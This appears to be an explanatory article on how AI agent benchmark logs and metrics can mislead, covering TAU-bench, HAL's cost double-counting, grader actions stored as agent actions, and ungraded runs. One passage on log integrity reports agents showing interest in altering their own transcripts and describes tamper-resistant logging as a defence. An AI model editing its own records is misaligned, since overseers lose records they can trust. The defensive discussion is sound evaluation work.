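# Reliability of automatically logged metrics for evaluating AI agents

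## How an agent's run becomes a log and a score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Developers usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with set criteria for success. Software gives each task to the agent, records what happens and reduces the record to numbers: the share of tasks passed, the money spent, the errors made and, where several agents work together, some measure of their teamwork. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores shape decisions about which systems to release, fund and deploy. A series of programs produces each score, and a fault in any of them can change it.

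### The parts of an evaluation

The *model* is the language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up a reservation or edit a file on its own. The *scaffold* is the prompts, tools and control loop that let it do such things, and the model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as a code repository, a web browser or an airline's database. Some benchmarks add a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays a customer. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. The *grader* is the code or model that decides whether a run passed. The *harness* is the software that starts each run, hosts the environment, records the run and passes the record to the grader.

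In practice, the scaffold is not always separate from the benchmark and the model. Kirgis and colleagues note that many benchmarks come with their own scaffold, and that model providers build part of the tool-calling software into their interfaces.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a harness that comes up throughout what follows, is led from Princeton University and was built to test many agents under the same conditions and publish cost beside accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. They also released the logs, encrypted so that automated scrapers do not carry the benchmark answers into training data. The project's home page, Princeton University's *HAL*, now shows a total of 26,597 runs and a notice that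 the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring how reliable agents are.

### One flight change on TAU-bench Airline

TAU-bench (or τ-bench) is the company Sierra's benchmark for customer-service agents. TAU stands for tool, agent and user. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) presents two versions, one set in a shop and one at an airline. The airline version has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent can reach the database only through 13 tools, six of which can write to it.

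A policy document sets out the airline's rules. The tools enforce some of them, for example by returning an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules itself. For instance, the free bag allowance varies with membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

Each task consists of an instruction for the simulated user and a *reference solution*, and the agent sees neither. The reference solution contains the database changes that the benchmark's designers consider correct, plus any facts the agent must tell the customer.

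In Yao and colleagues' example run, the simulated user is instructed to play Mia Li, a customer who wants to change her latest reservation to go to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline cannot change it, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The agent starts from a different text, which contains the airline's policy and the current time, 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Under this policy, the airline does not modify basic economy tickets and cancels them only within 24 hours of booking.

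The user first asks for a flight change. The scaffold sends the model the policy, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. Each such request is one *model call*. The model can reply with a message for the user or with a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it requests the details of reservation JK9O19. The tool, an ordinary Python function, returns the details, which show a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the day before. The scaffold adds this result to the conversation and calls the model again.

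The ticket is 21 hours old, so the agent may cancel it but not change it. The agent offers to cancel it and make a new booking, and the user tells it to just cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool, which changes the status of JK9O19 in the database to "cancelled". This is the run's first change to the database, since the earlier call only read from it. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so it can't tell if the agent misdescribes an action.

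The conversation continues until the simulated user issues a stop marker. (On other benchmarks, a run may end when the agent submits an answer or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.) The grader then compares the final database with the one the reference solution would produce, and searches the agent's messages for the exact text of required facts, such as an amount of money. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the grader multiplies the two results, so the run passes only if both checks succeed. The rest of the conversation's wording and the number of times the agent looks things up don't affect the score.

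Suppose the reference solution for Mia Li's task is to cancel JK9O19 and then make one booking to San Francisco. A run that stops after the cancellation gets 0, even if the simulated user said "just cancel it" and never asked for the new flight. An agent that cancelled another customer's reservation would also get 0, so the two cases cannot be told apart from the grade alone.

When HAL runs the benchmark, its harness gives each task its own identifier and records the model calls through a logging tool called Weave. It also counts *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. It then turns the 50 grades and the total cost into one row of a public table. The top row of HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard is for OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting with a tool-calling scaffold. It lists an accuracy of 56% (28 of 50 tasks), a total cost of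 $11.36, and a link to the logs.

Two other rows show how much accuracy alone leaves out. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on HAL's general-purpose scaffold, also reached 56%, but for $42.11. And o4-mini, at the same high setting but with a different scaffold, scored 18%. The score therefore describes a model and a scaffold together. The table also has a "runs" column. In that column, a run means a complete pass through all 50 tasks, and every row lists only one.

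### What the log holds

The *log* is everything the harness stores about a run, including its settings, model calls, timings and grade. The *transcript* is the part of the log that shows messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in order. Kirgis and colleagues divide the material into inputs (everything given to the agent before it acts), execution (the loop of model calls, tool calls and results) and outputs (the final submission, the reason the run stopped, and the grading). Their scheme also tracks which component produces each item, roughly as follows for the flight change.

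| Part of the log | What it contains | Who writes it | In the flight-change run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task, rules, starting data | Benchmark | Airline policy, Mia Li's instruction, the database |
| Inputs | Tools, prompts, stop conditions | Scaffold | Descriptions of the 13 tools |
| Execution | Reasoning, messages, tool calls | Model | Request for JK9O19, offer to cancel and rebook |
| Execution | Tool results and errors | Environment | "Basic economy", later "cancelled" |
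| Execution | Customer's messages | Simulated user | "In that case just cancel it" |
| Outputs | Final state or answer | Agent, through the environment | The database after the last tool call |
| Outputs | Grade and the grounds for it | Grader | 1 or 0 for each check, and their product |
| All three | Settings, timings, token counts | Harness | Model name, start time, cost |

The third column matters because several writers contribute to one transcript, and their words are not equally reliable evidence. The word "cancelled" in a tool result comes from the code that changed the database, while in a message from the agent it is only the agent's account. The record of who produced each entry is called its *provenance*, and an analyst who loses it can easily count a customer's complaint as an agent's error.

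The inputs are often the hardest part to recover because they are scattered across the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can take considerable work. They also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, since loose or brittle grading can turn clear behaviour into a misleading score. How complete a log must be depends on the question. An analyst looking for signs of skill in failed runs may need only the execution, but one deciding whether an agent cheated also needs the full instructions, because those determine what counted as cheating.

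### Four kinds of number

Metrics computed from a log fall into four groups. *Outcome* measures record whether runs passed. *Resource* measures cover tokens, money, time and the number of steps. *Error labels* mark what went wrong, such as a failed tool call or a violated instruction. *Coordination* measures describe how agents sharing a task divided the work and used each other's results. TAU-bench Airline has only one agent, so it yields no coordination measures.

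Some of these numbers are counts that a program can make, such as the number of tool calls, tokens, error messages from a tool or messages between two agents. Two competent programmers working from the same complete log should get the same total. Other numbers depend on judgements, such as whether the agent ignored an instruction or whether one agent made real use of another's work. A person or an *AI judge* (a language model asked to read a transcript and label it) makes these judgements.

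The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports both metrics that can be counted and metrics that require interpretation. It covers 6,390 transcripts from agents built on nine models, which attempted 71 cybersecurity exercises. The institute's staff told the agents to call a tool on every turn, but a count of tool calls showed that two agents did so on fewer than half of their turns. Another finding, that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, required a person or program to interpret which messages were refusals. Both findings help explain pass rates, since an agent that declines a task and an agent that cannot do it both score zero.

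Some of the four groups contain both counts and inferences. Cost belongs with resources, but it is usually calculated by multiplying a token count by list prices, which change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. TAU-bench determines the outcome with an exact rule, so anyone with the final database and the messages can reproduce it. Concluding from that outcome that the customer got proper service is a further inference.

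*Beyond Task Success* (2026) introduces TAE-Bench, a set of 191 long tasks. Its harness records the status of every tool call, the files the call produced and the associated state. The benchmark reports accuracy, resource consumption and an "effective interaction rate" separately. The rate is an inference from the recorded calls, because evaluators judge their usefulness against a map, drawn up by people, of the evidence an agent may legitimately need. They credit calls that obtained such evidence or prepared the way for it.

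### Pass rate and pass^k

The most common outcome measure is the *pass rate*, the share of runs that passed. With one run per task, this is the number of tasks passed divided by the total number of tasks. With several runs per task, the evaluator calculates the share of runs that passed for each task, then averages those shares across tasks.

For a customer-service agent the pass rate hides something that an airline would care about. An agent that handles a request correctly four times out of five will mishandle it for every fifth customer. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

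pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator counts every possible group of k attempts, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only successes. Each group has the same chance of being all successes, namely p^k if the agent's true chance on the task is p, so the share of such groups is right on average.

If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts at a task, the estimate for k = 1 is 4/5, or 0.8, which is the ordinary pass rate. For k = 2, there are 10 pairs of attempts and 6 contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.6. For k = 5, the only group is all five attempts, which includes the failure, so the estimate is 0. Raising the observed rate to the power k would give 0.64 for k = 2 and 0.33 for k = 5. Estimates made this way are too high on average because they treat the observed rate as the true chance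 of success.

The similar-looking *pass@k*, common in tests of code generation, is instead the probability of at least one success in k attempts, so a reader who confuses the two symbols will badly misjudge the agent. For the same task, pass@2 is 1 because every pair of attempts includes a success.

In Yao and colleagues' results, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of attempts on the shop version of the benchmark, but its pass^8 there was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of passing every task on each attempt, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. So GPT-4o must have been nearly certain to pass some tasks and poor at others, which the pass rate alone could not have shown. Estimating pass^k for any k above 1 requires repeated attempts at each task, and HAL's airline leaderboard has only one attempt per task.

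### Reliability and validity

Repeating a whole test can change the score. On TAU-bench, the database tools behave identically each time, but the agent and the simulated user both generate text by random sampling, so the conversations differ and some tasks switch between pass and fail. On a 50-task benchmark, each switch moves the score by two percentage points. This variation is *random error*, which raises scores as often as it lowers them. Averaging over more runs reduces it.

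*Bias* shifts scores in one direction, and averaging over more attempts doesn't remove it. If the reference solution for a task is wrong, an agent that follows the airline's policy may fail that task on every attempt. Its score would then be zero whether the evaluator ran five attempts or fifty.

A measurement has *reliability* if repeating it gives the same number, and *validity* if the number means what people take it to mean. The steady zero is reliable but invalid, and researchers have found wrong scores on this benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues divide validity into two kinds, using terms from the classical theory of experiments. *Internal validity* means that the score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and *external validity* means that this ability carries over to real use. They treat safety as a separate concern, since an agent can reach the right final state through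 dangerous steps. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent might, for example, break the policy by acting without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass.

The kind of validity in question can depend on what the score is meant to show. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token limit that cuts an agent off early. The limit undermines internal validity if the score is meant to show what the agent can do in general. If the score is only meant to describe the agent under that limit, it may be sound, but it may not predict how an agent with a higher limit would perform, which is a question of external validity.

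"Reliability" can also describe the agent rather than the measurement. HAL's dashboard for the 50 airline tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, uses the word this way and rates agents on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety alongside accuracy. The agent with the lowest accuracy there, 21.3%, has the highest score for consistent outcomes, 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the agent ranked first overall. An agent can be very consistent by failing the same tasks every time, but pass^k would give it no credit for that because it counts only repeated success.

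## Recording actions, tokens and cost

Every measure described so far, from pass^k to total cost, relies on the log matching what happened during the run. The log comes from *instrumentation*, extra code that writes an entry for each event of interest. Most tracing tools store each entry as a *span*, a record of one operation with its name, start time, end time and a list of named values. If one operation begins while another is still running, the inner span stores the identifier of the outer one, its *parent*. The outermost span has no parent and is called the *root span*.

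A developer can record model calls by wrapping the function that makes them. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives a short example using OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such records. Before sending the request, the wrapper opens a span, which is a record of one operation, and adds the provider and the requested model. When the response arrives, the wrapper adds the response's identifier, the model that answered, the reason generation stopped and the token counts. If the request fails, the wrapper records the type of error. It closes the span in both cases. A similar wrapper around each tool records the tool's name, arguments and result.

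Sentry, a company that makes monitoring software, places these spans side by side under one span for the whole agent run. Mia Li's flight change would produce a tree like this:

```
agent run: flight change
├── model call: request details of JK9O19
├── tool call: return the reservation
├── model call: offer to cancel and rebook
├── model call: request the cancellation
└── tool call: set JK9O19 to "cancelled"
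```

Most trees are larger. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025) recorded 148 agent runs on research questions and software repairs, with 1,987 spans in total, or about 13 per run.

### Where to capture events

An evaluator can log an agent's activity at several points between the model and the machine the agent works on, but each log records only part of that activity.

| Place of capture | What it records well | What it misses |
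|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The order of steps, the agent responsible, tool calls that the scaffold rejected | Retries inside the client library, and anything the developer did not instrument |
| Model provider's client library | Exact requests and responses, token counts, response identifiers | The execution of tools, and model calls through any other client |
| Tool server | Tool names, arguments and results, whichever agent made the call | Model calls, reasoning, tokens, and tools that run elsewhere |
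| Operating system | Processes, network requests and delays, with no change to the agent's code | The reason for an action, and work on other machines |

Logging inside the scaffold gives the most readable log but takes the most upkeep. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that, for each new agent framework, engineers have to find places to attach the instruments, translate the framework's operations into standard terms, test the output and repeat the job as the framework changes. The resulting log can still have gaps. According to the documentation of Honeycomb, another monitoring company, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code labels its spans with the model, the tool and the conversation, but does not fill in the standard fields for token usage, so a program that totals those fields would get no token count.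 Some scaffolds also store subagents' records in separate files.

Logging in the client library comes closest to recording what the provider bills, but it captures tool results only when the scaffold includes them in the next request. If a run ends on a tool call, as on TAU-bench when the agent transfers the customer to a human, the log omits the last result. The log can also mix the agent's calls with those of the simulated user, in which case the evaluator has to label each call to compute the agent's cost alone.

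Providers can also record calls themselves. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers send traces from its platform to their own monitoring tools. If the simulated user runs on another company's model, these traces cover only the agent's side of the conversation.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* include conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to reach tools on separate servers. These do not help with TAU-bench, because its tools are Python functions inside the test program.

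OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of a tool that works at the operating-system level to record requests, errors and delays in running Linux programs without changes to their source code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs in the core of the system. Recording at this level can help capture activity that a scaffold's log leaves out, such as files an agent reads through a shell command. In the flight-change run, the tool would show traffic to the model provider but not the cancellation, which only changes data in the test program's memory.

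An evaluator who records events in two places can compare the two records. If the client library recorded twelve responses for a run but the scaffold's log contains eleven model calls, the log is missing one call. The comparison requires an identifier that appears in both records, and the response identifier works well for model calls.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Two scaffolds can record the same call under different names, so OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for what a span should contain. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the operation type and the provider for every model call. They only recommend the response identifier, the model that generated the response, the stop reason, and the input and output token counts.

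Recording the text of prompts and responses is optional, because the text may contain private data. Holloran notes that the setting for message content defaults to "no content". With that default, an evaluator gets timings and token counts but no transcript. Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save space. Sampling has to be off in a benchmark, since each discarded trace is a missing run.

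The conventions define input tokens as the total, including *cached* tokens. These are tokens at the start of a prompt that the provider has already processed for an earlier call and charges for at a lower rate. Providers differ in whether they include cached tokens in their main input count. If an agent sends 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them cached, OpenAI's `prompt_tokens` field would show 10,000, while Anthropic's `input_tokens` field would show 1,000, with the other 9,000 in a separate field. If a program copies both fields into one column, the Anthropic call appears to be a tenth the size of an identical OpenAI call.

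The correct calculation for either provider starts from the same three numbers:

cost = (total input − cached input) × input price + cached input × cache price + output × output price

Some providers charge a separate rate for writing to the cache, which adds another term to the cost calculation. Holloran advises keeping prices outside the log so that nobody has to alter recorded counts when prices change. Kapoor and colleagues state that HAL's published costs use the prices of 24 September 2025. Anyone with correct token counts can recompute those costs at today's prices.

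A span should also cover the whole operation, including automatic retries. If a provider refuses a request because of heavy traffic and accepts it on the second attempt, the agent has waited for both attempts. If the retry code is outside the span, the log shows one quick success and understates the delay.

These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in a post that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran found everything in it still marked "Development", meaning names can change. The count of tokens written to the cache already has different names in two versions, `cache_creation` in the text from before the move and `cache_write` in Holloran's code.

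Older logs differ more. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the field for the provider's name, and version 1.40 added fields for cached tokens (Greptime, 2026). OpenTelemetry instructs existing tools built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones. Two up-to-date tools can therefore both follow the conventions and still produce logs that need different queries. An evaluator should store the version of the conventions with the log.

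### Inspect's log file

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, uses its own log format, which includes the grades as well as the calls. Its documentation page *Log Files* describes one log per evaluation task. By default, each log is a compressed `.eval` file, typically an eighth of the size of the same log in plain text. A header holds the task, the model, the settings, the total token usage, the overall scores and a status of "started", "success" or "error". The "samples" follow the header, each with its input, output, target and score. A sample attempted once corresponds to a run, and Inspect numbers repeated attempts as "epochs". The functions in Inspect's *Log Dataframes* turn the file into tables with one row per log, sample, message or event.

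Agent logs are highly repetitive because the scaffold resends the whole conversation with every model call. If a log stores each request in full, its size grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored repeated messages only once. Together with better compression, this made typical agent logs ten times smaller.

The provider still bills for the repetition. If an airline policy takes up 4,000 tokens and the agent makes 20 model calls, the policy alone accounts for 80,000 input tokens, though it may appear only once in the file. An analyst who estimates cost from the length of the transcript, instead of using the token counts the provider returns, will get far too low a figure.

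By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. These records are enough to check that the setup works, but an evaluator who may later need to verify exactly what the model received on any other call must turn on full logging before the run.

Inspect's *Changelog* (2026) shows how easily recording errors arise even in a framework under constant maintenance. In October alone, its developers corrected the following:

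- On 6 October, they changed the cost calculation to use the price of the model that actually served a request, which can differ from the one requested. They also began storing response identifiers for every model call, even without full logging.
- On 19 October, they fixed an undercount of tokens in cases where one call to a provider sends several billed requests.
- On 25 October, they stopped logged messages from changing when an agent later edited the same message in memory.
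- On 28 October, they closed a gap that had let agents' commands bypass the transcript.

The error with edited messages can occur whenever a log entry only points to an object in the scaffold's memory, because any later change to the object also changes the entry. To prevent this, the instrument should copy the content when the event occurs. Anyone who reanalyses an old log should check which version of the framework wrote it, since a software fix does not repair existing files.

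Interrupted evaluations can also inflate cost totals. When an evaluator retries one, Inspect writes a new log that reuses the runs that had already finished. It leaves the old log in place, so a program that totals every log in the folder can count those runs twice.

### How one model call counts twice

Nested spans cause a similar error in HAL's published costs. HAL's harness records calls with the tracing tool Weave, and its scaffolds can reach different providers through LiteLLM, a wrapper library that gives them all one interface. Liu found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) that some model calls leave two spans in the log.

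1. The scaffold calls the wrapper library, and the tracing tool opens span A.
2. The wrapper calls the provider's own client library. The tracing tool monitors that library too, so it opens span B with A as its parent.
3. The provider receives one request and returns one response, with one identifier and one set of token counts.
4. The client library hands back the response. The tracing tool copies the token counts into B and closes it.
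5. The wrapper passes the same response to the scaffold. The tracing tool copies the same token counts into A and closes it.

Suppose the call used 4,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens on Claude Opus 4.1, for which Kapoor and colleagues list prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens.

| Span | Parent | Response | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
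| A (wrapper) | none | r1 | 4,000 | 100 | $0.0675 |
| B (client library) | A | r1 | 4,000 | 100 | $0.0675 |
| Sum of all spans | | | 8,000 | 200 | $0.1350 |
| Sum of root spans | | | 4,000 | 100 | $0.0675 |

The provider charges $0.0675, but HAL's harness summed every span and got $0.135. Each span is correct on its own, so an error check on individual entries would pass both.

Liu's remedy is to sum only root spans or to keep one span per response identifier. Dividing the total over all spans by the total over root spans is a quick test for double counting. A ratio of 1 means no call is counted twice, and a ratio of 2 means every call is.

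HAL's airline leaderboard lists a cost of $149.98 for the tool-calling scaffold with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning. Liu added up the root spans in the log for that row and got $74.99. The listed cost is exactly double, so the 50 tasks actually cost about $1.50 each, not $3.00, though a reader could believe either price.

The two remedies can give different answers on other logs. Summing root spans works in this case because the outermost span of each model call carries the token counts. If a scaffold puts all its calls under one span for the whole agent run, that span may have a grand total, or it may have no token counts, in which case the sum is zero. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommend recording token counts on the agent's span, and the conventions for model calls recommend recording them on each call's span too. Adding up every span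 in a log that follows both recommendations doubles the total.

Removing duplicates by response identifier can fail because the conventions do not require the identifier, and a total on an agent's span does not belong to any single response. For a log with an unfamiliar structure, it is safer to select only the spans for model calls, keep one per response identifier, and compare their sum with any total on the agent's span. These steps do not detect requests missing from the log, as in the undercount that Inspect's developers fixed. The provider's bill is the best check for those.

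### Why uneven doubling matters more

Liu compared the reported usage with the root-span usage for 134 complete passes through HAL's benchmarks. The reported usage was exactly double the root-span usage in 70 passes and correct in 46. Of the other 18, one had no token counts and 17 had other ratios, as would happen if only some of their calls went through both libraries. Across the 133 passes with token counts, the reported cost was 36.5% higher than the root-span cost.

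The route a pass's calls took determines whether its recorded cost is doubled, and that route depends on the scaffold and the provider. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the recorded costs were correct for all ten passes with the simplest scaffold but about double the true cost for most passes with the other two. A reader comparing the scaffolds would overestimate the added cost of the more elaborate ones.

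An error that doubled every cost would not affect comparisons between agents. HAL plots cost against accuracy and marks the *Pareto frontier*, the agents for which no rival is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Doubling every cost leaves the order of the agents and the ratios between their costs unchanged, so the same agents stay on the frontier. The error would mislead only people who use the dollar figures for budgeting.

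Doubling the recorded cost of some agents but not others can remove an agent from the frontier. Suppose agent A passes 50% of tasks for $20 and agent B passes 46% for $15. Both belong on the frontier, since A is more accurate and B is cheaper. If the harness doubles only B's cost, B appears to cost $30 and pass fewer tasks than A, so a reader has no reason to choose it.

The same problem affects the two agents tied at the top of the airline leaderboard, o4-mini at $11.36 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $42.11. As listed, Claude costs 3.7 times as much as o4-mini. If the error doubled only Claude's figure, the true ratio is 1.9, and if it doubled only o4-mini's, the ratio is 7.4. Readers cannot tell which ratio is right from the listed costs alone. HAL's maintainers have confirmed the error and posted a notice, but as of 3 November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs.

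Kapoor and colleagues removed duplicate Weave entries when they prepared transcripts for their own log analysis, but the code for the cost column did not remove them. A harness can avoid this inconsistency by removing duplicates from its log before any other program reads it.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

HAL's airline logs also contain actions that the agent never took. TAU-bench's environment keeps a list of every action it executes. To compute the correct final database, the grader resets the data and replays the reference solution through the same function the agent used. The environment therefore adds these actions to the list, and HAL stores the whole list as the agent's actions.

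If the agent in Mia Li's case cancelled JK9O19 but never made the booking that the reference solution also requires, the stored list would contain four actions.

| Position | Action | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up JK9O19 | Agent |
| 2 | Cancel JK9O19 | Agent |
| 3 | Cancel JK9O19 | Grader |
| 4 | Book a flight to San Francisco | Grader |

HAL's records lack the last column. An analyst who saw only the first two columns would conclude that the agent cancelled the reservation twice and then made the right booking, and would struggle to explain the grade of 0. The analyst would also count three database changes, although the agent made only one.

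Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete reference solution. A developer who trained a new model on those records would be training it on the benchmark's answers while believing they were an agent's work.

Liu separated the two sets of actions using the logged model outputs from the same runs, which contain every tool call the agent requested. Liu matched these calls in order against the stored list by tool name and arguments, and attributed the unmatched actions to the grader. To test this method, Liu replayed the actions and compared the resulting grades with the recorded ones, using tasks whose reference solutions have at least two actions (not counting those that end a run). Replaying the full stored lists reproduced 70% of the grades, and replaying them without the actions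 attributed to the grader reproduced 92%.

The grader's actions are sometimes in the middle of a list, so cutting off the end would not have removed them all. In some runs, HAL's general-purpose scaffold hands the customer to a human, which triggers the grader, and the harness then adds a closing message. Liu first looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each list and missed 73 records where they were in the middle.

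The remedy is a *provenance tag*, a field on every entry that identifies which component wrote it, such as the agent or the grader. The logging program should set the tag when it records the event, based on which component made the call. It should not take the tag from the model's text, which could contain any label. Liu also recommends that the grader replay the reference solution in a separate environment, or at least write to a separate list. An analyst can then count the agent's actions with a single filter. The same tags on model calls separate the agent's tokens from those of the simulated user or an AI judge.

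### Who can write to the log

A provenance tag is useful only if nobody can change it afterwards. The grader altered HAL's records by accident, but people or agents can also alter a log on purpose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had shown interest in altering their own transcripts. It described this in an August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

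The basic protection is to keep the log outside the agent's environment. The harness should run on a different machine, or at least under a different account, and send entries to storage the agent has no password or key for. Inspect, for example, can write its logs to remote storage such as Amazon's S3. This protects the stored entries, but some of their content still comes from inside the environment. A tool result from a machine the agent controls is weaker evidence than the database of an airline simulation that the agent can access only through fixed tools.

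The storage should also be *append-only*, so that the harness can add entries but nothing can change or delete existing ones. Ordinary log files aren't append-only. Inspect's functions, for example, let a user load a log, edit it and write it back to the same place. This is useful for correcting a wrong score after a manual review, among other things. Inspect keeps a history of later edits to tags and metadata, including their provenance, but stores it in the same file. For an audit, the evaluator should keep the original log unchanged and store corrections as a separate version.

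Hashes make changes detectable. A *hash function* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and with a good one nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a fingerprint. To chain the entries of a log, the harness computes for each entry

h_i = H(h_(i−1) | e_i)

where e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, h_(i−1) is the fingerprint of the previous entry and the vertical bar means that the two are joined together. Each fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries before it. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, the fingerprint stored with it no longer matches. Replacing that fingerprint causes a mismatch at entry 41, and so on to the end.

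Someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the chain. The harness should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside that person's control, such as an external auditor. If the auditor holds the fingerprint of entry 100, they can detect any change, deletion or reordering among the first 100 entries. Later entries can still be altered undetected until the next fingerprint is sent.

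A valid chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the harness computed it. The entries may have been false when they were written, and events may be missing, because an unrecorded call leaves no gap in the numbering. The chain also doesn't identify who wrote an entry. That requires a digital signature made with a secret key, and even a signature shows only that someone with the key approved the entry. If HAL had chained its airline logs from the start, all 58 records in which the only tool calls were the grader's would still have passed verification. Liu could detect that error only because the logs also held the models' original outputs.

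## Runs that crashed, timed out or were never graded

A run can have a complete log but no grade. The grader is a separate program that normally starts after the agent stops, and a crash or an unexpected ending can prevent it from starting. The harness still needs a number for every run before it can average them. It can guarantee one by setting each grade to 0 at the start and letting the grader overwrite it, or by writing 0 whenever an error interrupts a run. Either way, an ungraded run gets the same 0 as a run that the grader checked and failed.

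It is defensible to score crashed, timed-out and ungraded runs as 0 by default, because an agent that delivers nothing has not helped the customer, and excluding these runs would favour agents that crash on hard tasks. But many runs go ungraded for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, and readers cannot identify those runs from the stored 0.

### How a run ends without a fair grade

Evaluators usually run each task in a *container*, an isolated software environment with its own files and a set share of memory and processor time. The container is one of several places where a run can stop early.

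| How the run ends | What the log usually shows | What a 0 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The system kills the container | The transcript stops in the middle of a command | Possibly only that the machine was too small |
| The model provider returns an error | An error code after the last retry | Nothing about the agent |
| The scaffold sends a malformed message | A rejected request, or just an early end | A fault in the software around the model |
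| The run reaches a limit on time, steps, tokens or cost | A stop reason that names the limit | The agent did not finish within the limit |
| The agent refuses | A message that declines the task, or silence | Unwilling, not necessarily unable |
| The conversation ends in a way the grader does not recognise | An ordinary closing message and no entry from the grader | Nothing, since the work may be complete |

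Kirgis and colleagues note that when timeouts cut runs short, small gains in an agent's efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy. They also distinguish hard refusals, in which the agent declines the task outright, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without an explanation. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will find many hard refusals but few soft ones, which look much like runs in which the agent got stuck.

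Malformed messages can end a large share of a benchmark's runs without any visible error. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) describes a 30-task pilot of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on the shop version of τ²-bench, Sierra's successor to TAU-bench. The pilot used the benchmark's standard software, which reaches the model through LiteLLM, the wrapper library also involved in HAL's double counting. Anthropic's interface accepts a conversation only if the matching results directly follow the tool calls. In at least 30% of the pilot runs, the sequence of calls and results was malformed and the run ended there, but the harness reported no error.

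Kaliyev and Maryanskyy replaced the part of the harness that builds the conversation, about 700 lines of code, and left the tools, tasks, database and scoring unchanged. They then completed 600 runs with no infrastructure errors. If the harness had counted the broken runs as failures, no agent affected by the bug could have scored above about 70%, and comparing one with a model that avoided the bug would have partly measured the message format.

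### The Generalist runs on HAL

HAL's airline results contain a larger case, in which the software worked as written but the grader often never ran. HAL tested each of nine models with Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for TAU-bench, and with its own general-purpose scaffold, the HAL Generalist. Liu compared the two on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. In HAL's published results for those tasks, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could reasonably have concluded that a general-purpose agent does much worse on a specialised job.

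TAU-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that closes it, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated user replies with the stop marker. The Generalist runs its own loop to completion, sends the user one closing message and exits.

Suppose the Generalist handles Mia Li's flight change correctly. It cancels JK9O19, books the flight to San Francisco and sends a last message to confirm. The simulated user thanks it but doesn't include a stop marker. Because the scaffold has already exited, the conversation never formally ends, so the grader does not compare the databases and the harness stores a 0.

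Liu counted a run as graded if its stored actions included the grader's copy of the reference solution or if it had a positive grade. By this test, 98% of Tool-Calling runs reached the grader, but only 51% of Generalist runs did. The ungraded runs ended after a median of nine actions, far below any limit, so they had not run out of steps.

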